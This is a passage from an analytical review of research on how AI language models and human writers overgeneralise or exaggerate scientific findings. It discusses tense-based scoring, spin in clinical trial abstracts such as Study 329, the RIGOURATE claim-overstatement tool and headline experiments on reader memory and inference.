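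Models varied widely around this average. With the accuracy prompt, DeepSeek's net rise increased from 26 to 67 and ChatGPT-4o's from 45 to 60, while LLaMA's was already so high that it could barely increase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Asking for accuracy therefore backfired badly for one model, moderately for a few others and not at all for Claude, so the result doesn't show that it backfires in general.

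To explain this result, Peters and Chin-Yee point to experiments in which people told not to think of something thought of it more, though they warn against treating models as if they were people. A more ordinary possibility is that asking for accuracy led some models to add a firm concluding sentence in the present tense. Comparing the length and structure of the summaries under the two prompts would help show whether this happened.

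### Compared with summaries by medical experts

For each of the 100 full articles, the researchers also had a summary from NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarise new research for doctors. The expert summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles, but the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds ratio for these AI summaries was 6.72 against the articles and 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70) against the expert summaries.

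The second figure is also an odds ratio, although the paper's abstract describes it as "nearly five times more likely". If 30% of the experts' summaries had generalised conclusions, for example, about 68% of the AI summaries would have them, a little over twice the share.

Peters and Chin-Yee point out that these experts were writing for other experts, and that a university press office might have done worse. Sumner and colleagues found exaggeration in press releases, which supports this caution. The comparison therefore shows that three models generalised more than careful specialists did, but it provides little evidence about how the models compare with most people who write about science.

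Some accounts of the study broadened its findings further. In *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters's own university, Utrecht, said that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although the coders had judged only whether the conclusions were broader. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify. But the comparison with experts involved only 600 AI summaries, none of them by Llama.

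### Mostly a measure of tense

In the counts for the four older models, the number of summaries that gained a generalised conclusion equals the number that moved from past to present tense, and the number that lost one equals the number that moved back to the past. This holds in all eight combinations of model and prompt with a breakdown by type of shift, though the paper doesn't discuss it. For example, when GPT-4 Turbo summarised all 200 abstracts with the simple prompt, 41 summaries gained a generalised conclusion and 41 moved to the present tense, while 51 moved to generics and five moved to recommendations.

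This is probably because generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations nearly always are. A text that contains either already counts as generalised because of its tense, so the other two codes add nothing to the total, and in practice the combined score measures how often a model changed the past tense to the present.

Some of those changes matter little, but a summary with a minor change and one with a serious change each count as one overgeneralisation. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek's summary said it "is associated with" fewer, and still specified adults with obesity and the comparison with no surgery. Another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk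 of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which turns a correlation into a cause.

Two invented summaries of the dulaglutide trial show how far the score can depart from scope:

- "Dulaglutide improved blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes."
- "Over 26 weeks, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide improves blood sugar control more than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, but does not change their body mass index."

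The first leaves out the dose, duration, comparison and result for body mass, but counts as restricted because it is in the past tense. The second includes all of these details but counts as generalised.

A journal's house style also affects the score. Generalised conclusions appeared in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science journals. GPT-4 Turbo's net rise was 30 on the medical abstracts and three on the others. Leading medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, so a model that writes in the present tense, as many science writers do, will score badly on their abstracts. It could hardly score badly on the science abstracts, because only 12 of them did not already have generalised conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical texts, so it is hard to say how much those models overgeneralise other kinds of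 research.

Hedging does not affect whether a summary is labelled as broader than the abstract. GPT-3.5 wrote that "the results suggest" caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase a type of irregular heartbeat. The abstract used the past tense, "did not", so the summary counts as broader even though it is more tentative. One broader sentence is enough for the whole summary to get the label, so longer summaries are again more likely to get it.

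Reporting the three codes separately would partly fix this, because readers could see whether a model mostly changed tenses or also dropped quantities and gave advice. Counting the qualifiers each summary keeps, as in the nap example, would also catch a missing dose or comparison group.

### Whether broader wording is an error

In the essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts the counts but argues that whether a generalisation is a mistake depends on what the summary is for. An abstract is one of the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper. In the discussion section, scientists are expected to interpret their results and connect them to other work, and often generalise far more than the models did. Readers also want a summary to explain what a finding means. On this view, many of the "overgeneralisations" are normal inferences, and the study measures how closely summaries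 follow the wording of abstracts but doesn't show that the models distorted the evidence.

Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated much of this. They accept that generics can make science easier to understand, that science depends on generalising, and that readers reasonably want to know what a result means for them now. They judged summaries by their fidelity to the source texts and didn't assess whether the texts' own generalisations were justified. They defend this standard by arguing that someone who asks only for a summary has not asked for new inferences. They also respond to the point about hedging, arguing that a broader claim with "may" or "suggests" is still a problem if the scientists avoided the claim because they lacked evidence for it.

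The results for full articles answer part of Grawitch's objection, because the models had the whole text, including the discussion, and their summaries were still more generalised than the articles. The specialists at NEJM Journal Watch also wrote useful summaries without broadening the findings much. But the objection about tense still holds, since "is associated with" seems a fair way to report a result that the reader has no reason to think is no longer true.

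Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, agree with Grawitch that the right amount of detail depends on the reader, but draw a less comfortable conclusion from it. They describe the value of a summary of length L as

V(L) = R(L) × U(L) ÷ C(L)

Here R is how much of the source text the reader can reconstruct, C is the attention it takes to read the summary, and U is whether the reader can safely act on it. At first, shortening a summary reduces C faster than R, so the summary's value rises. Below some length, the summary omits the conditions under which the finding holds, and U drops towards zero. The paper reports no measurements of these quantities, so the formula is only a way of laying out the argument.

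That critical length varies with the task. A researcher deciding which papers to read needs only the direction of the dulaglutide result, whereas someone writing a treatment guideline also needs the dose and the 26 weeks. Spitale and Germani argue that such conditions are part of a research finding, so a claim that omits them is a different claim. They worry most that a summary written for the first reader will reach the second with nothing to show its intended use. They call this a prediction because nobody has yet tracked an AI summary as it passes between such readers. However, they cite an older study of how scientists passed on one claim, in which distortions of this kind appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications.

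They also give the best counterargument. People who don't read an AI summary usually read nothing, and a summary that is slightly too broad may well be better than that. Critics instead compare AI summaries with what an expert would have written.

Both sides would benefit from asking whether the change in wording could alter a decision. Changing "was" to "is" in the surgery summary probably would not, but leaving out that the dulaglutide trial lasted 26 weeks might influence a doctor considering years of treatment.

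### How people and models interpret generics

A change from past to present tense matters less if readers interpret the two in the same way. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this with 432 people. Of these, 192 were laypeople, defined as having at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 had higher degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each person rated 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent papers. Six were generics, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six were in the past tense, and six were hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Each conclusion appeared in all three forms across participants.

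The raters used five-point scales to judge how widely the finding applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings from each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Across all groups, raters judged both past-tense and hedged conclusions to apply modestly less widely than generic ones, by 0.36 and 0.30 points respectively on a five-point scale. They rated past-tense conclusions slightly more credible than generic ones (by 0.05 points) and hedged conclusions less credible (by 0.14 points), so a writer need not lose credibility by keeping a result in the past tense.

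The groups differed more. This table shows how far each group's ratings of generics were above or below those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes "statins reduce" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands. Switching from generic to past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely a finding applied by 0.49 points more than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' ratings by 0.24 points more than laypeople's. Laypeople still thought that past-tense findings applied widely, and Peters and colleagues conclude that advice to write in the past tense may not prevent lay readers from overgeneralising. This weakens the case for a score that depends on tense, at least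 for summaries aimed at the public. It also weakens the case for one of the 2025 study's remedies, making chatbots report results in the past tense.

When asked how best to report a treatment result, 64% of people chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% chose the past tense and only 6% chose the bare generic. DeepSeek's answers were mostly similar, but ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. This is consistent with the frequent generics in AI summaries but doesn't explain them, because a model's survey answers need not reflect how it writes.

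Fifty chats with one model are also not equivalent to 50 different people, so the results for the models are less certain than their sample size suggests. The raters saw single sentences without context, so a high rating for "all people" could mean that the rater believed the finding was universal, or only that the sentence sounded that way.

### What 2026 models do

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 test on a large scale with the newest models. Grawitch ran the test's three prompts on one article, the 2025 paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The broader wordings did not reliably appear, though he rightly calls this result anecdotal.

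Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The temperature was 0, and the prompts forbade adding anything not in the record. On a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful), the summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, by far the lowest of six marks. A low temperature and a strict prompt were evidently not enough to prevent such claims. But one person marked only 51 pairs of records and summaries, and an unsupported claim is not necessarily an overgeneralisation.

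The best recent evidence is about longer reports that draw on many sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines *smoothing* as drawing a conclusion that some of the cited sources partly support, but that is stronger or broader than the sources as a whole justify. The paper's program extracts a report's main conclusions. For each one, an AI agent searches the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. A model then groups the evidence by topic and scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). This avoids the problem with tense, because a conclusion in the present tense gets a 1 if the evidence justifies it.

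The table shows the results on one of their four sets of research questions, with 404 to 445 conclusions per system.

| System | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

One common pattern was scope expansion, in which a report turned a result from one setting into a general rule. For example, one report stated that image models based on self-attention need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. In the sources, these models took less compute to train in some comparisons, but some had as many parameters as the alternatives or more, and they overfitted more when data were scarce.

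The model's scores are rough. A person who rated a sample of the same conclusions gave a 3 or more to only 62% of those the model had scored 3 or more. Two people's ratings differed about as often as the model's differed from one person's, so the large gaps between systems are more reliable than the exact rates.

Claude's advantage from 2025 does not appear here, although the task is different. Instructions also helped this time. Telling Sonnet 5 to match its claims to the evidence cut the share of conclusions scored 3 or more from 61% to 44%, and adding the full text of the sources cut it to 25%. For Luna, the two measures together cut the share from 29% to 12%. The full text mattered because Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, relying on search excerpts for the rest.

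Some of the newest models also make the opposite error, qualifying claims too heavily. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, so that each would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.30 qualifications per 100 words that the original paragraph did not support, compared with 0.04 in the scientists' own versions and 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's. GPT-6 Astra also softened 38% of the scientists' claims and retracted 8%.

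Two doctoral students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers and found that most of the retractions they examined were justified. But they also judged 60 added qualifications, mostly by the same model, and both agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong.

The models added almost no such qualifications when the prompt asked only for polishing. When it asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, without mentioning reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as when it was told to prepare for peer review. In 2025, a request for accuracy had made several models' summaries broader. The two results don't conflict, because revising a paragraph is a different task from summarising a paper, but a test that counts only overgeneralisation would not detect the added qualifications.

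## When the source text itself exaggerates

Peters and Chin-Yee compared most of their AI summaries with abstracts, and Wright and Augenstein compared press releases with abstracts. Abstracts are short, usually free to read and written by the scientists who did the study. But scientists want others to read and cite their papers, and some abstracts claim more than the study found. A summary that repeats such an abstract is completely faithful to it but still misleads readers, much as news stories pass on the exaggerations in press releases.

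### One summary, three verdicts

A trial of antidepressants in teenagers shows how much the choice of source text matters. *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (Keller, Ryan and colleagues, 2001) reported on 275 adolescents who took paroxetine (sold as Paxil), the older drug imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks. Paroxetine's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, funded the trial, which is usually known as Study 329.

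The abstract concludes that paroxetine "is generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". Suppose an AI system summarises the paper as "In a trial of 275 adolescents with major depression, paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated." A checker who has only the abstract will mark this summary as fully supported. Peters and Chin-Yee's coders would even find it more restrained than the abstract, because it uses the past tense.

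The full paper is less favourable. Before a trial starts, researchers normally choose its *primary outcomes*, the results by which they will judge the treatment. Study 329 had two, both based on a depression scale where patients started at about 19 points. One was "response", which meant finishing with a score of 8 or less, or at least halving the starting score. The other was the average change in score. Keller and colleagues also named five secondary measures in advance.

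Paroxetine beat placebo on four of these seven measures and came close on two more. It did neither on the seventh, the average change in score, although this was a primary outcome and Keller and colleagues had used it to calculate how many patients they needed. The paper also gives response rates of 63% for paroxetine and 46% for placebo, but these count only patients who finished with a score of 8 or less, while the definition of response also included anyone whose score had halved. A careful checker with the full paper would call the evidence mixed and mark "effective" as exaggerated.

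Le Noury and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, later reanalysed the trial's data. The average score fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain, according to MDedge's *Paroxetine found neither safe nor effective*. None of the outcomes chosen in advance showed a significant benefit. Le Noury and colleagues also found more harms with both drugs than with placebo. The original team had recorded some adverse events under milder names, such as "mood lability" for what Le Noury's team classed as suicidality.

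| Source | Relevant content | Verdict on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Concludes that paroxetine is effective and well tolerated | Supported |
| Full paper | Better than placebo on four of seven measures, with no benefit reported for one primary outcome | Exaggerated |
| Trial data | No significant benefit on any planned outcome, and more harms | Unwarranted |

The first two comparisons measure fidelity, and the third measures warrant. The two measures can rank summaries differently. A second AI system might write that paroxetine "did not lower the average depression score significantly more than placebo". That would be more useful to a doctor, but a checker with only the abstract would mark it as unsupported, because the abstract doesn't give that result, and would give the misleading summary a better score.

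The data are limited, since Le Noury and colleagues had the original case report forms for only 34% of the participants, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. "Paroxetine does not work in adolescents" would also be too strong, because a non-significant difference doesn't prove that a drug has no effect. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the true difference anywhere from 0.7 points in placebo's favour to 3.9 points in paroxetine's. Scientists themselves often treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* covers 120 treatment comparisons, and the trial authors concluded that there was no benefit in 54% of them. Only three of the 94 trial reports mentioned uncertainty when drawing conclusions.

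Most checkers can't get a trial's data, and journals may be slow to warn them. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents. Yet the publisher put no notice on the Study 329 paper about the drug until it added an expression of concern in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). A program that looked for retractions and warnings would have found none for 24 years.

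A checker testing whether a model follows the text it receives should compare the summary with that text, even if the text exaggerates, but testing whether patients get reliable information requires at least the full paper.

### Spin in trial abstracts

Many abstracts of clinical trials make a disappointing result look better than it was. Medical researchers call this *spin*. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Boutron and colleagues define spin as reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", that present a treatment as beneficial although the primary outcome showed no significant difference, or that distract readers from that result.

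Boutron and colleagues examined 616 reports of trials published in December 2006. They kept the 72 with a clear primary outcome that showed no significant difference, and two people read each one.

| Part of the report | Abstracts with spin | Main texts with spin |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 38% | 29% |
| Discussion | (none) | 43% |
| Conclusions | 58% | 50% |
| Any of these | 68% | 61% |

The last row comes from *“Spin” in wound care research* (Lockyer and colleagues, 2013). An AI system that faithfully repeated the conclusions of the study's 72 abstracts would repeat spin in 58% of its summaries. The rate for abstracts in general must be lower, since the study picked trials whose authors had a reason to spin.

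*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports that later audits found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of such trials, depending on the medical field. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* reviews 71 trials on myeloma, a blood cancer, and finds spin in 25 (35%). Most of those 25 used optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging".

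The full paper can also contain spin. Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, found spin in 57% of 93 abstracts and 67% of the main texts. A checker should therefore rely on the numbers in the results section, where Boutron and colleagues found less spin than elsewhere in the main text, and treat the paper's conclusions as claims that also need checking.

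The scales for claim strength and scope would detect some spin, such as causal wording that the study can't support or a result extended to other kinds of patients. They would miss an abstract that leads with a successful secondary outcome and plays down the primary one, because each sentence could be accurate and cautious.

Catching this requires comparing the outcome the researchers planned to measure with the one they emphasise. Ajdovec and colleagues tested whether small open models can tell if two descriptions refer to the same outcome. For example, "pain" is not a full match for "pain severity and knee range of motion". Three models voting together reached an F1 score of 0.78 on 2,496 pairs. Older programs trained specially for the task scored 0.87 to 0.90, though on a set that included duplicates. The same comparison would work for AI summaries if the checker can identify the primary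 outcome.

### How language models respond to spin

In a 2014 experiment, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues gave 300 clinicians one abstract each about a cancer trial that had failed on its primary outcome. Half got an original abstract with spin, and half got a version rewritten without it. Clinicians who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10.

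In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 22 language models the same question about 30 pairs of abstracts from that experiment. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial when the abstract had spin. Spin changed every model's ratings more than it had changed the clinicians' ratings.

Part of that shift is reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts differ from the originals in facts as well as wording. One original abstract reports that an extra test helped doctors find precancerous changes in 14.4% of women with mildly abnormal smears, compared with 11.4% without it. The rewritten version gives the rates for all the women, 21.8% and 19.9%, which did not differ significantly. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 after the original and 3 after the rewrite.

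The rewritten abstracts can also be too negative. One says that a breast cancer treatment "was not more effective" than its comparator, although the confidence interval ran from a 26% lower risk of progression to a 14% higher risk.

But the clinicians saw the same changes in facts and wording, so those changes can't explain why the models' ratings shifted nearly five times as far. The clinicians may have been more suspicious of the spun abstracts. They rated those trials as less rigorous, even though they rated the treatments as more beneficial.

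The models could often detect spin when Yun and colleagues asked about it directly. They were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even the models that detected spin well gave higher ratings to treatments in spun abstracts.

Yun and colleagues also had the models summarise each abstract for a ten-year-old. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract, so simplifying the text had not removed the spin. However, no people rated the summaries, and the size of the gap depended more on which model rated the summary than on which model wrote it. Yun and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models made the spin worse or only passed it on.

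When Yun and colleagues changed the prompt so that the models decided whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the average shift fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. They also tested 150 abstracts from other medical fields, using GPT-4o to write the versions without spin. For these abstracts, the shift under the original prompt was smaller (1.99 points), and the new prompt reduced it less. All 22 models are now old, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current ones.

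### Claims in abstracts, discussions and conclusions

AI systems often read only the abstract, because publishers charge for the full text or the system doesn't open it. Thelwall therefore tested whether a model would rate the same result as more certain in the abstract than elsewhere in the paper.

Thelwall took articles from eight journals published by MDPI, covering fields from agronomy and electronics to healthcare and the humanities. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, received the full text of each article and identified its main result. It then rated how strongly the authors claimed that result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). Thelwall excluded more than half of the articles, mostly because they lacked one of these sections. The remaining 14,149 articles ranged from 193 (Humanities) to 2,955 (Healthcare) per journal.

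In six of the eight journals, the model rated the claims in the discussion weakest. The strongest claims were sometimes in the abstract, as in Healthcare and Molecules, and sometimes in the conclusion. In Humanities and Social Sciences, the three sections got similar ratings.

Thelwall shows the size of these differences only in a chart and reports that most are statistically significant. This is little evidence that they matter, because even tiny differences are significant in samples this large. If the ratings in a journal with 2,000 articles had a standard deviation of 1 point, a gap of 0.1 points would be statistically significant.

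Thelwall did not compare the model's ratings with people's, arguing that how models interpret the sections is what matters because they will pass the findings on to users. This is a fair defence, but the model rated all three sections at once, with their headings. It may have rated discussions lower because discussions are usually cautious. A model given only an abstract might also interpret it differently from one given the whole paper. A better test would use several models and show them each section separately, without its heading. Thelwall acknowledges that one model and one publisher may not be representative.

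A claim can be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion without being exaggerated. Authors have less room for qualifications in the abstract, and the discussion may be more cautious than the evidence requires. Fewer articles used cautious words such as "might" in the two journals with the most mathematical content, Electronics and Fractal and Fractional, possibly because a proved theorem doesn't need them. Someone has to compare an abstract with the evidence to find out whether it exaggerates.

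### RIGOURATE: comparing a paper's claims with its own evidence

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, built a system that makes this comparison within a single paper. It works in three steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** The system splits the abstract and introduction into sentences and keeps those that present the authors' own findings or contributions, leaving out background and earlier work.
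2. **Retrieve the evidence.** For each claim, it searches the rest of the paper for sentences, figures and tables that support it.
3. **Score the overstatement.** It compares the claim's wording with that evidence and gives a score from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), along with a short explanation.

To get training examples, James and colleagues had eight language models carry out these steps on 872 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences. The models chose the claims and the evidence by majority vote, which produced 10,641 claims. Each model then scored every claim once using only the paper and once more with each peer reviewer's comments added. Adding the reviews raised the scores slightly, by 0.028 on average. James and colleagues used only papers to which all reviewers had given the same overall score. This probably made the reviews more consistent,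 but it excluded papers that the reviewers disagreed about.

People checked samples of the results and found that the models had classified over 98% of 200 sentences correctly in the first step and over 91% of 100 pairs of claims and evidence in the second. To check the scores, two people with PhD-level knowledge of the field each rated 30 claims from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha between their ratings and the models' scores was 0.62. That is fairly good agreement for such a subjective judgement, but 30 claims is a small sample, and the figure doesn't show how well the two people agreed with each other.

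James and colleagues then trained smaller models to do the work alone. To measure how close their scores came to the average scores of the eight models, they used the *concordance correlation coefficient*:

C = 2 r s₁ s₂ ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. The coefficient is 1 only if every pair of scores is identical. Suppose a model scores every claim 0.2 too high, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation is 1, but the concordance is only 0.08 ÷ 0.12, or 0.67. Concordance is therefore the better measure when the scores themselves matter, not just the order of the claims.

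The best trained model, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that used both text and images, reached a concordance of 0.578, up from 0.323 before training. Its scores were off by 0.15 on average. The best of the untrained models, some of them much larger, reached 0.493. These figures measure how well a small model imitates a panel of other models, and only the check with 30 claims connects that panel's scores to human judgement.

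### Four versions of one claim

To show how the scores work, James and colleagues took a claim from an earlier paper and wrote stronger and weaker versions of it, keeping the evidence the same. The earlier paper is about embeddings, which move towards the origin (the centre) of a mathematical space as a model trains.

| Score | Wording | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The movement towards the origin is "one of several dynamics" that organise the space | Matches the evidence |
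| 0.2 | The space "is directed towards the origin during training" | Leaves out the conditions under which this happens |
| 0.6 | There is "a consistent inward movement", which "clarifies under-represented regions" | The evidence shows a trend, and nothing directly about those regions |
| 0.85 | "We formally prove" that the embeddings converge at the origin | The paper has experiments but no proof |

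The order is sensible, but the average error is 0.15, so the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 means little. A claim checker would label the last version false, not just exaggerated, because a paper either contains a formal proof or doesn't.

Only the wording changed, so the example can't show how much the score depends on the evidence. A system that merely reacted to words such as "prove" and "consistent" could produce the same order. James and colleagues found that claims with higher scores contained more words such as "fully", "completely" and "guaranteed". They could test this by keeping "we formally prove" and replacing the evidence with a real proof, which should bring the score close to 0.

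### Using it on AI summaries

RIGOURATE scores claims that authors make about their own work in machine-learning papers. Using it on AI summaries would require extracting the claims from the summary instead of the paper. The extraction instructions would also need rewriting, because they are designed to find sentences that promote the paper's contribution, and a summary may exaggerate something else.

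The second step needs a bigger change, because its instructions are to find only evidence that supports the claim. For "paroxetine was effective", that search would probably return the four measures on which the drug beat placebo and could easily miss the average change in score. Singha Roy and colleagues' program for measuring smoothing avoids this problem by also searching for contrary evidence.

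The scoring model would need new examples from other fields, scored by people who know those fields. Machine-learning conferences publish their peer reviews, but many medical journals don't, so reviewers' comments would often be unavailable. A trial's planned primary outcome could serve a similar purpose. Even then, the system could check a claim only against what the authors chose to print. It would not have detected the adverse events that the original Study 329 team recorded under milder names.

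Scoring each claim in both the abstract and the summary would show where an exaggeration came from, much as Caulfield and Bubela's two ratings did for headlines. For example, if the abstract scores 0.2 and the summary 0.6, the AI system has added exaggeration. A developer could reduce such additions by making the model follow its source more closely, but that would not remove exaggeration already in the abstract. To correct that, the model would have to read the rest of the paper and sometimes contradict the abstract.

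## Testing what readers come away believing

Comparing a summary with its source can reveal an exaggeration, but not whether the exaggeration misled anyone. Some readers discount bold wording, while others read a causal claim into a careful sentence, as Gershman and Ullman's participants did. Researchers therefore have to test readers to measure the harm directly.

The basic experiment needs one article and two headlines, one accurate and one misleading. The researchers decide at random who sees which headline, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Afterwards everyone answers the same questions. Memory questions cover what was in the article, and inference questions ask readers to apply it to something new. After an article about falling burglary rates, a memory question might ask how far the rate fell, and an inference question might ask whether a shop owner should expect more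 break-ins next year. The harm is the difference between the groups' average scores:

harm = average score with accurate headline − average score with misleading headline

Memory and inference need separate scores, because someone can remember every figure and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

### Headlines that stress a minor point

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014). The misleading headlines in these experiments were true but emphasized a secondary point in the article.

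Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes both experiments. In the first, 51 students at the University of Western Australia read invented news stories about burglaries or deaths in natural disasters. Each story reported a small recent rise and a larger long-term fall. Half the students saw a headline about the main trend, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and the other half saw one about the recent rise, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". On a surprise quiz, the first group got 58% right and the second 46%. The magazine calls the second group's result "12 percent worse", but the gap is 12 percentage points, or about a fifth fewer correct answers.

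The students also read opinion pieces, but the headlines on those had no effect on memory. Ecker and colleagues found, however, that misleading headlines affected readers' inferences and intentions as well as their memory, so a memory quiz alone would not have measured all the harm.

In the second experiment, 47 students read made-up reports of crimes such as a financial scam. Each report came with a photograph of the culprit, a victim or the prosecutor. The headline and first paragraph focused on one person, but not always the one in the photograph. The students then rated how positively they felt about the people in the photographs. They generally preferred the victims and prosecutors to the culprits, but rated them more negatively when the headline was about the culprit.

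This result is relevant to video thumbnails and Google Discover, where the headline and the picture can come from different sources. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to believe false headlines when the accompanying AI-generated images looked realistic and seemed to offer strong evidence.

Ecker and colleagues give two reasons why reading the article doesn't undo the headline's effect. The headline gives readers an interpretation, and they fit the rest of the text to it. Readers also find it hard to update their memory after discovering that their first impression was wrong.

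A 2021 experiment at James Madison University in Virginia had a different result. Its 138 students read articles on topics including solitary confinement, stem cell research and wildfires, and remembered them equally well whether the headlines were accurate or misleading. But students who read the stem cell article under a misleading headline made more inferences that didn't fit the article's main point. The study concluded that a misleading headline affects neither memory nor reasoning if people read the article sufficiently, a broader claim than its results support.

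### Exaggerated headlines about research

In *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane tested headlines that overstate scientific findings. Each person saw an accurate headline, an exaggerated one or one phrased as a question. Some saw only the headline, and others also read the article. The researchers asked three questions to test memory, which they call recognition, and three to test inference, which they call comprehension.

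Carcioppolo and colleagues' first experiment, with 629 American adults, used a Cosmopolitan article headlined "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer". The research behind it had found a modest increase in risk. When the headline was accurate, people who read the article scored 0.73 points higher on memory (out of 3) than people who saw only the headline. When the headline was exaggerated, reading the article made almost no difference to memory scores. The researchers suggest that the exaggeration left an impression that the article could not correct.

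There may be a more mundane explanation. A rough reconstruction from the published averages and tests suggests that people who saw only the exaggerated headline scored slightly higher on the quiz than people who saw only the accurate one. If so, they had less to gain from the article. Among people who read the article, inference scores were similar for accurate and clickbait headlines.

The second experiment was larger, with 1,674 people and three articles. One was about a study of older people walking in London. Its accurate headline was "London air pollution cancels positive health effects of exercise in those over 60", and the exaggerated one was "Pollution wipes out benefits of exercise, study suggests". Another was about HIV in mice. Its exaggerated headline said researchers had eliminated the virus "from the genomes of living animals", and the accurate one added that this had worked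 in 30% of the test mice. The third exaggerated headline linked how people drink coffee to psychopathic tendencies, although the study had found no significant link for any specific bitter food or drink.

The table shows the average scores out of 3. Four are in the paper's text, and the others are approximate, calculated from the differences it reports.

| Headline | Memory, headline only | Memory, full article | Inference, headline only | Inference, full article |
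|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.68 | 2.06 | 1.63 | 1.83 |
| Question | 1.10 | 1.80 | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Exaggerated | 1.13 | 1.87 | 1.02 | 1.66 |

Among people who saw only the headline, those shown the exaggerated version scored about 0.55 points lower on memory and about 0.61 lower on inference than those shown the accurate one. Reading the article reduced these gaps by roughly two-thirds, to 0.19 and 0.17. This matters for AI summaries because people who see one often don't open the page, as Agarwal and Sen's experiment with AI Overviews showed.

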